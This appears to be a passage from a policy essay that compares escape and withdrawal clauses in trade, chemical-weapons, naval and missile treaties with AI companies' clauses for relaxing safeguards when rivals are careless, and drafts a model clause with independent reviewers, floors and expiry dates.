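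Escape clauses probably preserved the trade agreement and helped to widen it, since many governments would not have signed without them. Article XIX deserves only part of the credit, because the easier routes relieved much of the pressure. OpenAI's downward clause would cause the company some embarrassment and might save it money, so it would belong nearer to the top row of the table than to the middle one.

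### When the temptation surges

An escape clause can also help when both sides become more tempted to cheat at the same time. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990) models two countries that together produce 2 units of a good each year. Under free trade each consumes 1 unit, so the volume of trade, *V*, is the difference between a country's output and 1, and it changes from year to year with the countries' shares of production.

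A tariff shifts part of its cost onto the other country, and the more the two trade, the more this is worth. If each country's demand falls by one unit for every unit rise in price, a country that cheats on free trade gains *V*²/6. Doubling the volume of trade therefore quadruples the temptation. Cheating also ends cooperation, which costs the country ω in lost future gains, so free trade lasts only while *V*²/6 is at most ω. Above the critical volume *V*₀ = √(6ω), the lowest tariff that keeps both countries from cheating is

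(*V* − *V*₀) / 2.

If ω is 0.027, the critical volume is about 0.4.

| Volume under free trade | Gain from cheating on free trade | Lowest tariff that prevents cheating | Tariff if cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

In the last row, a rule requiring free trade would collapse, and both countries would end up with a tariff of 0.4. By accepting a tariff of 0.2 during the surge, they keep the agreement and can return to free trade afterwards. Bown and Crowley (2013) tested the theory on American antidumping and emergency tariffs and found the pattern broadly consistent with it.

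If the model applies to AI, developers might preserve an agreement through a sudden breakthrough by all relaxing their safeguards a little. But a new AI system is likely to be most dangerous at the time of a breakthrough. Helfer describes the same concern about treaties in general, that escape clauses permit departures when compliance may matter most. Unlike a temporary tariff, relaxed safeguards could do harm that restoring the original standard would not undo.

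### The right to reply with gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations, which are statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Under the usual reservation, a state was bound only towards other parties, and was no longer bound towards any enemy that broke the Protocol or whose allies did. These reservations made the Protocol largely a promise not to use such weapons first, and allowed one state's breach to lower the standard for its enemies.

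In the Second World War, no country used gas on a large scale on the European battlefields, although Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Both sides had large stocks, and Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. In 1942 Winston Churchill publicly warned that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt promised retaliation in 1943.

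Fear of retaliation is one explanation for the restraint, and the cases where states did use gas support it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. German advisers also wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents of their own.

Other explanations do not depend on retaliation. Gas would have slowed armies that relied on rapid movement, and it endangered the troops that used it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that military traditions mattered a great deal, because armies that had never made gas part of their way of fighting were slow to see opportunities for it. Richard Price emphasised the moral stigma against gas in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). These explanations are compatible, and their effects cannot be separated in the European war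 because fear of retaliation, military doctrine and stigma all favoured restraint. The use of gas in Ethiopia and China suggests that stigma alone was not enough to prevent it.

Even if fear of retaliation prevented gas attacks, the written reservations to the Geneva Protocol may have contributed little. Germany had joined without one, and nobody expected it to leave a gas attack unanswered. A state needed weapons to deter an attack, and the Protocol gave Ethiopia and China none. The reservations mattered more for membership, because they let governments that would not give up the right to retaliate join by promising not to use gas first.

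In one wartime case, the source of a gas release was unclear at first. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari sank an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed dozens of people, but investigators traced it to the ship, and no retaliation followed. Italy had earlier stretched the right to retaliate in kind when it defended its use of gas in Ethiopia as a reply to other kinds of atrocities.

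Many states later withdrew their reservations. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans its members from possessing chemical weapons or using them under any circumstances, even in retaliation. The permission to retaliate was thus a step towards a stricter rule, although the change took almost seventy years and the newer treaty has inspectors.

### The naval escalator

The closest precedent for a downward clause comes from the naval treaties signed between the world wars. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The London treaty of 1930 limited smaller warships for Britain, the United States and Japan, and included an "escalator clause". If building by a country outside those limits threatened a party's security, that party could announce an increase in its own tonnage, and the other two could then increase theirs in proportion. The US Office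 of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* records that all three retained tonnage in 1936 under this clause and a neighbouring article.

By then Japan had announced that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference to negotiate a successor. Britain, France and the United States signed a new London treaty without it. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the text, which had two provisions for responding to countries outside the treaty.

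One of the escape clauses in the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 was automatic. The treaty reduced the maximum size of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the reduction by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit went back up. Britain had committed itself to 14-inch guns for five new battleships before the deadline and was left with them, while the United States still had time to fit 16-inch guns to its next ones.

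Under the other response, in Article 25, if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, each party could choose to depart from them as far as it considered necessary for its security. It first had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party would be free to depart until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, unless they had agreed otherwise.

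| Date | Event | Battleship limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 1936 | Britain, France and the United States sign | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns |
| 1 April 1937 | The deadline passes without Japan | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns |
| 5 February 1938 | The three ask Japan about its plans | Unchanged |
| 12 February 1938 | Japan declines to disclose them | Unchanged |
| 31 March 1938 | Britain and the United States give notice | Unchanged |
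| 30 June 1938 | The three sign a protocol | 45,000 tons, 16-inch guns |

The evidence against Japan was thin. Time reported that the three governments had heard of 46,000-ton battleships, while a question in the House of Commons mentioned 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). Around the beginning of March, a French diplomat insisted that his government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. He also warned that France would face grave consequences if the limit collapsed. Britain and the United States took Japan's refusal to answer as sufficient.

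They were right about Japan, but their estimates were too low. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato, which displaced well over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japan also used the response to justify itself. *Navy Strength*, on Papers Past, reports that Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and said Japan would have to build larger ships if ships of more than 35,000 tons followed, though Japan had already started building two such ships.

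France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. According to Hansard, the British government had wanted a limit below 45,000 tons, but no agreement on one was possible. Britain promised not to exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and asked other European countries to do the same.

The higher limit nevertheless spread. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, and the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reports that the Soviet Union signed one in July. Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Japan, which was outside the treaty, had led to a 29 percent increase in the permitted size of a battleship for six other countries, some of which had no obvious reason to fear it.

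The escalator clause preserved the agreement but lowered its standard. Without the new agreement reached through consultation, the parties could have abandoned every limit on battleships after three months. The treaty had no rule for returning to the old limit, and one would have been hard to apply because under the treaty a battleship counted as serviceable for 26 years. The outbreak of war in September 1939 soon made the new limit irrelevant, so nobody can tell how long it would have held.

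The clause also directed attention to the wrong country in Europe. Germany had begun the Bismarck in 1936 and declared it at 35,000 tons, although it displaced more than 41,000. The treaties required governments to exchange details of their ships but provided no inspectors to check them. The parties missed Germany's false declaration, although they correctly judged an outsider that refused to answer.

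### Leaving for "supreme interests"

Later arms control treaties mostly replaced partial escapes with a right to withdraw completely. The usual formula, which dates from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give notice, typically three or six months in advance, and describe those events. Helfer notes that these treaties generally let the withdrawing state judge whether its reasons are sufficient.

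Rosendorff and Milner suggest that arms treaties rarely contain escape clauses because sudden domestic pressure to cheat is less common in arms control than in trade. The naval treaties suggest another reason. A government can cancel a tariff in a day, but a new weapon remains and rivals plan around it, so a temporary escape from an arms treaty could easily have permanent effects.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could strike first and expect to survive the reply. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had kept its own obligations in the meantime,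 and the treaty survived.

In December 2001 the United States used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause and gave six months' notice, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles. It did not claim that Russia had broken the treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never entered into force. Russia had made its ratification of START II depend on the ABM Treaty.

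The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended after the United States and Russia accused each other of breaching it. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later said Russia had deployed it. Russia denied this and claimed that the missile, the 9M729, had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States said those launchers could fire only defensive interceptors.

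America's NATO allies accepted its finding, but no court or neutral inspector ruled on either charge. Much of the American evidence was secret, which made it harder for outsiders to judge. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

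American officials also cited China as a reason to leave, because it had never been a party to the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned type. The alleged breach gave them a justification for a withdrawal that some of them also wanted for other reasons. Again, a party used the clause to leave, and the notice period did not produce a settlement.

In one earlier case, a notice period allowed time for talks that delayed a withdrawal. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

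### What companies' policies lack

The treaties differ a good deal among themselves, and the table sets three of their arrangements beside OpenAI's downward clause.

| | WTO emergency barrier | Naval escalator of 1936 | ABM and INF withdrawal | OpenAI's downward clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imports seriously injure an industry | A non-party exceeds the limits | Events jeopardise supreme interests | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards |
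| Who judges | The government, subject to WTO rulings | Each party | The withdrawing state | OpenAI |
| Before acting | Publicised investigation | Notice and three months for talks | Six months' notice | Confirmation, risk assessment and public acknowledgement |
| Duration | Normally four years | Until the treaty expires | Permanent | Not stated |

AI companies differ most clearly from treaty members in having no equivalent of the WTO's judges. A rival that believed OpenAI had wrongly called it careless could complain in public, but it could not bring a case and win the right to a remedy. The steel dispute shows why this matters, since the United States returned to its commitment after losing a case and facing lawful retaliation. Governments can lose this advantage, as the decline of the Appellate Body shows.

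States also have more ways to check one another's claims than AI developers do. The INF Treaty allowed inspections at missile sites for 13 years, and both countries could watch by satellite. The American accusations concerned missiles that Russia tested after those inspections ended in 2001, although inspectors could visit only declared sites and might have missed them anyway. No outside evaluator has comparable rights at every leading AI developer, and satellites cannot show how well a model resists misuse.

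Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state also can't rewrite a treaty alone. Britain had to persuade France and the United States to accept a new tonnage limit, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy without asking any rival.

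Because the parties negotiate a treaty together, they know which conduct will release the others from their obligations, and they have accepted that consequence. OpenAI's rivals never agreed to the conditions under which the company may relax its safeguards, and they do not have to tell it what they are building.

This contrast is sharpest for trade. The Geneva Protocol and the naval treaties had no inspectors and no court that could settle a dispute quickly, and each party judged for itself whether its reasons were good enough. These treaties are closer to the developers' situation than trade agreements are, and less reassuring. The Protocol failed to protect countries that could not retaliate, and the naval limits gave way because of a country that had never accepted them.

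Accountability at home may also matter. Human rights treaties often let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer describes studies that found autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, while democracies did not. The democracies' suspensions were usually limited and properly explained, perhaps because courts and voters could hold those governments to account. AI developers answer to boards and investors, but not to voters or to a court that would review a decision to relax safeguards.

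Treaties also allow more time than the AI industry usually has. The United States disputed the INF violation for almost five years before it gave notice, and naval ships took years to build. An AI developer's lead over its competitors could be shorter than six months, so a company bound by a six-month notice period might lose its market position before it was allowed to respond.

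## Designing a clause that reciprocates without lowering the standard

An AI developer can borrow treaty provisions for outside findings, notice periods and end dates if it shortens the deadlines. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its clause, which gives it an opportunity to add such provisions. The features below would suit a developer that wants some right to relax its safeguards without lowering everyone's standard.

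### When a developer may relax

The trigger should be narrow, letting a developer relax its own safeguards only if a rival has made a dangerous model generally available, or published its weights, with safeguards below a stated minimum. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, and testers can buy access to it. The case for relaxing also applies only to released models, because people whom one company turns away cannot switch to a model that another keeps for its own staff. A rival whose filter fails should have 30 days to repair it, so that a single jailbreak does not count as carelessness.

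OpenAI compares a rival's safeguards with its own, so a rival with the same clause could treat OpenAI's relaxation as a reason to relax too. A fixed minimum above the level that triggers relaxation prevents this. On a scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 10, suppose that A and B normally keep their safeguards at 10, may relax only if a rival is below 5, and never go below 7. If C releases a model at 4, A and B may each drop to 7 in response, but neither can cite the other's relaxation, because 7 is above the trigger. If A relaxed by mistake, B would stay at 10, whereas a rule of following the lowest rival would lower B's safeguards too. This works as long as nobody underrates a developer at 7 by more than two points.

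Someone other than the company should decide whether the trigger has been met, because the company saves money if it has. Anthropic already has rules for choosing the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with its staff, their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The same kind of reviewer could judge a rival's release after hearing the rival's side. If the evidence remained unclear, the company would keep its safeguards. Upward duties should stay in force by default, so a company could stop delaying only if the reviewer found good evidence that it had lost its lead.

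After the finding, the company should give public notice and wait, perhaps for 30 days. The developer of a hosted model can use that time to add filters, which would be better than the company lowering its own standard too.

The longer a company waits to respond, the less the clause deters rivals. Suppose the contest lasts a year, and testing the rival's model, giving the rival time to repair it, waiting for the reviewer's report and giving notice take a month each. The rival then has a head start of a third of the contest. Under the earlier payoffs, that is the longest head start that still deters a rival if the responding company's stronger safeguards leave the rival with an extra payoff of 1. With any further delay, the rival gains by defecting. A clause this careful is therefore better suited to dropping safeguards that have stopped working than to deterring rivals.

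### What it may relax, and how far

The response should affect only the safeguard that the rival's release has made nearly useless. A rival's weak biology filters do not make it less important to protect model weights, monitor employees' use of unreleased models or prevent misalignment, so those measures should stay in place. This limit would also settle whether OpenAI's clause covers security controls.

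The reviewer could estimate how much harm the safeguard still prevents. If 95 percent of would-be attackers would switch to the rival's model, and it would serve them 95 percent as well, the safeguard still prevents just under 10 percent of the harm. A clause that allowed relaxation only below 10 percent would require both figures to be very high. That would exclude nearly all new capabilities, because the rival's model is usually some way behind on them.

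The margin has to be larger than the developer's likely error in rating its own safeguards. One possible measure is how long a skilled team needs to get past a filter. Suppose an outside team takes 10 hours to defeat the rival's filter, and the developer's own tests typically overstate its filters by a factor of two. A filter that the developer rates at 15 hours would really last 7.5, less than the rival's. Requiring a rating of 30 hours would mean the filter really lasts 15. If the same outside team tested both filters, a smaller margin would be enough.

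A margin is almost worthless against an open-weight model, because anyone can strip out its refusals, so the clause has to rely on its floor. The floor should consist of measures an outsider can check, such as a working filter for requests about biological weapons, a reward programme for people who find ways around it, and monitoring of accounts. Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever others do, is a good example. The staffing minimum and board approval that Williams and Freund suggested would also fit. The floor should also limit the combined effect of all relaxations, measured against the original safeguards.

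### How a relaxation ends

Each relaxation should expire after, say, 90 days unless the reviewer renews it, and sooner if the rival repairs the fault or the reviewer's finding proves wrong. An expiry date works better than a promise to restore safeguards once the rival has improved, because a rival that has released an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, and the promise might never take effect. An expiry date also weakens the ratchet, since no developer has to volunteer to be the first to restore the old standard.

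A company that invokes the clause should face a penalty, and the trade models support one that discourages routine use without making members leave. A fine would be hard to set for companies that value a few weeks' lead very highly. A ban on releasing a more capable model in the affected area while the relaxation lasts would be more useful. It would have little effect on a company that only wants to stop an old filter from annoying legitimate users, but a company hoping to catch up with a careless rival would lose its main reason to invoke the clause.

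If using the clause were too burdensome, the company might rewrite its policy instead. The clause should therefore require the same public notice, and an opinion from the reviewer, before the company can amend the policy.

### Matching in the other direction

The company should also promise to raise its standard when rivals raise theirs. Anthropic's scenario for general upleveling is the best existing model because no careless competitor can cancel it. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy it.

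Two changes would strengthen the clause. The reviewer, not the company, should decide whether a rival's safeguard is better and whether adopting it would cost about the same. The company should also have a deadline, because a "significant effort" could last for years. It would have to match the rival's results but not its methods, so the rival could keep the design of its safeguard secret. If an outside team needed 40 hours to defeat the rival's filter and 20 to defeat the company's, the company would have to raise its figure to 40, by any method it chose.

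Because upward promises can stall while each company waits for the other, each still needs some safeguards that it adopts unconditionally.

### Answers other than weaker safeguards

A company can respond to a careless rival without becoming careless itself. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, relaxing in response lowers a lone defector's earnings by 4. Suppose another kind of response costs the defector *w* for the rest of the contest. With a head start of *h*, it deters defection if

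*w* ≥ 2 / (1 − *h*).

If *h* is 0.25, *w* must be about 2.7, or two-thirds of the loss from relaxing. The responding company earns 0 instead of 1 for the remaining three-quarters of the contest, so restraint lowers its payoff by 0.75, but the public faces one careless system instead of two.

A developer can easily publicize a rival's lapse, so the rival will believe the threat. But people discount accusations from a competitor, and a reviewer's finding would carry more weight. The damage would depend on who buys the rival's product. Banks and hospitals may care, while people who chose a model because it refuses less may find it more appealing after the news.

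A complaint to a regulator deters a rival only if the regulator can act against the conduct. Under California's law on frontier AI, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum in this industry, when a large developer breaks its own published framework or makes materially misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk. A rival that published a weak framework and followed it may not have broken any rule.

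Companies can also withhold cooperation, for example by excluding a careless developer from joint research or shared testing. They should not withhold warnings about attackers or security flaws, because that would harm the rival's users. Exclusion has no effect on a developer that never took part, and if several developers agreed to cut off a rival, they could be accused of organising a boycott.

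None of these responses is likely to reduce a determined defector's payoff by 2.7 on its own. Together they might deter a company that sells to cautious customers and needs good relations with governments. They add no danger, so a developer should try them before it relaxes its own standard.

### A model clause

With illustrative numbers, the clause might read as follows.

1. We will keep our published safeguards whatever other developers do, except as this clause allows.
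2. We may relax a safeguard against misuse only if an independent reviewer finds that another developer has made a model with the same dangerous capability generally available, or published its weights, with safeguards below our trigger level. The reviewer must first hear that developer and give it 30 days to correct the fault.
3. The reviewer must also find that our safeguard now prevents less than 10 percent of the harm it would prevent if the other model did not exist.
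4. We will publish these findings, notify the relevant regulators and wait 30 days before relaxing.
5. We will relax only that safeguard. We will keep it stronger than the other developer's by our published margin, and above our published floor, which is higher than the trigger level.
6. The relaxation will end after 90 days unless the reviewer renews it. It will end at once if the other developer corrects the fault or the finding proves wrong. Until it ends, we will not release a more capable model in the affected area.
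7. If the reviewer finds that another developer has a significantly better safeguard, and that we could match its results at similar cost, we will do so within 90 days.
8. We will amend this clause only after 90 days' public notice and a published opinion from the reviewer.

An annex would define the trigger level, margin and floor in terms of test results and specific measures. The trigger and floor would work best if several companies used the same ones, which raises a question of competition law.

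### Four policies and five events

The table compares the model clause with OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's appendix on competitors, and a policy that lists safeguards without mentioning rivals.

| Event | Model clause | OpenAI's clause | Anthropic's appendix | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells a dangerous model with poor filters and does not repair them | May relax one filter, down to the floor, for 90 days if the reviewer finds it nearly useless | May relax safeguards in that area to just above the rival's if it judges the added risk small; no end date | Keeps its own plan, but need not match careful competitors | Keeps its safeguards |
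| A careful rival looks careless | Keeps its safeguards during the review; restores them at once if the finding was wrong | Keeps its safeguards unless it confirms wrongly; then has no duty to restore them | Keeps its own plan, but may wrongly conclude that it need not match the others | Keeps its safeguards |
| An outsider publishes a dangerous model's weights | May relax a nearly useless filter, subject to renewal every 90 days | May relax as in the first row, with no end date | Keeps its own plan; duties to delay may lapse if the outsider will soon have a highly capable model | Keeps its safeguards |
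| A rival improves a safeguard | Matches the result within 90 days if the cost is similar | Has no duty to respond | Makes a significant effort to match if the cost is similar; need not delay | Has no duty to respond |
| A rival invokes its own clause first | Does nothing unless the rival falls below the trigger level | May follow, staying more protective than the rival | Keeps its own plan, but may no longer have to match the others | Keeps its safeguards |

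If companies always kept their policies, the policy without a clause would protect the public at least as well as the one with the model clause in every row except the fourth. The upward half of the model clause is therefore easier to defend than the downward half.

### Would unconditional standards be better?

If a careless rival adds a risk *r* and the company's relaxation would add a further *xr*, a downward clause makes the public safer only if it reduces the chance that the rival is careless by a share of more than

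*x* / (1 + *x*).

When *x* is 1, that chance must more than halve, as before. The model clause limits *x* to about 0.1, so a reduction of just over 9 percent would be enough. A 30 percent chance of carelessness, for example, would have to drop below 27.3 percent. But a clause with so many conditions may not reduce the chance even that much.

An unconditional standard is therefore better if the company will keep it. But a company that finds a promise too hard to keep can rewrite its whole policy, and a small, supervised exception might prevent that larger retreat. This argument for a clause is plausible for an old filter that open-weight models have made pointless. It is weak for security, internal monitoring and safeguards against misalignment, which no clause should let a company weaken.

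### Would anyone believe the floor?

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite gave rivals and the public good reason to doubt any promise a company makes to itself. A modest minimum standard is more believable than an ambitious one because the company has less to gain by dropping it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence that developers will restrain themselves without a promise from rivals, but nobody has seen the company do so while losing customers to a careless rival.

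A company could make the floor harder to abandon by including it in the framework it publishes under state law. Breaking it would then be a legal violation as well as an embarrassment. The same document should set the notice period for amendments, or the company could simply amend the framework to remove the floor.

### Could an outside judge see enough?

The reviewer needs much less access to check a narrow trigger than a broad one. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's safeguards without relying on Moonshot's account of them. A company that sells a model to the public can make testing harder by closing the testers' accounts, but it cannot easily hide a filter that does not work.

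The developer that wants to relax its standard should give the reviewer deeper access, because the margin and the floor concern its own safeguards. The protocols in OpenAI's November announcement on embedded assessments already cover a secure workplace for assessors, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They also cover disclosure periods before publication, which could delay a finding if the reviewer worked under the same terms.

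Reviewers will not be able to see some safeguards, such as a rival's protection of its model weights. Under the model clause, a company may never relax its own safeguards because of this uncertainty, but it also cannot be required to match a security measure that no reviewer has seen.

### Would the clause break competition law?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that writes its own clause and decides alone when to use it has made no agreement. In the Ethyl case, the FTC challenged pricing clauses without alleging an agreement between the companies, and it lost on appeal.

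The antitrust risk grows if developers negotiate a common floor, choose a reviewer together or promise each other a joint response. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections, such as those in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover such arrangements. A common standard for testing filters would probably be easier to defend than a common delay, because each company would still decide what to build and when to sell it.

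American antitrust officials have mostly said that safety work needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Companies can ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. A 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks gives some support for sharing technical warnings, but does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. The reviewer in the model clause could therefore publish test results with little antitrust risk, but should not pass one company's launch plans to another.

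Some companies want more certainty about antitrust law. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted Amodei's request for a narrow waiver because they feared it would strengthen the largest developers. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson used the phrase "moat-digging" to describe that bid. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.

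The proposal that has gone furthest in Congress is much narrower. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun to debate the defence bill by early November, after a procedural vote failed in July. It is unclear whether the final version will contain the exemption.

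An exemption for sharing information would help companies warn one another about a dangerous release, but it would not protect an agreement on how to respond. Whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection was still an open question in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about it. Until Congress or the courts settle that question, each developer would be safer adopting the model clause separately and deciding independently how to respond.

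### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, but it does not set a minimum level of safeguards. If a clause in a developer's framework allows it to relax safeguards depending on what competitors do, relaxing them under that clause would therefore seem to comply with the law.

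OpenAI's clause may not give the company this protection, because OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, and that document does not contain the clause. The document's promise about acceptable risk would still apply. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so California may be unable to enforce Anthropic's promises to match competitors or delay unless those documents repeat them.

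Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The public may learn of a lower standard only after it has taken effect. The model clause's 90 days' notice would be stricter, and a developer that included it in its SB 53 framework would violate the law by skipping it.

SB 53 also limits how far a developer can take rivals' releases into account. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model provides if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk because a rival's model gives the same dangerous answers, much as under Anthropic's first policy. However, the definition determines only which risks the framework must address, so a developer could still consider its rivals when deciding how strong its safeguards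 should be.

A developer that claimed, without any reasonable basis, to be more protective than a careless rival could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The law would probably do little about developers that sincerely overrate themselves, because it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework and keep to it, so the answers are probably much the same as in California. It allows higher fines for repeated violations, up to $3 million.

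The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and must not go ahead with a model that fails those criteria until they have reduced the risk. A signatory that relaxed its safeguards under a published competitor-conditional clause would therefore still have to show that the risk was acceptable.

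Rivals' releases can inform that judgement. OpenAI's governance framework lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments. The code also allows lighter testing of a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, but the reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a careless rival's model would not qualify. A provider might still try to write its rivals' conduct into its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission could challenge this, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger deterrent than California's.

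A federal law could set the minimum standard that companies struggle to promise. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A revision announced in November would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Asianet Newsable, citing Reuters, reports that senators were also negotiating a bill that would require developers of advanced models to implement safeguards and give the government a role in testing. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so any bill not passed by January will have to start again in a Congress with different leaders.

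A legal minimum would apply even to developers that never adopted a clause, and they could meet it without making any agreement with their competitors. If it were stricter than a company's own floor, it would override any clause that allowed the company to go lower. But a US law would not cover many of the strongest open-weight developers unless they do business in the United States.
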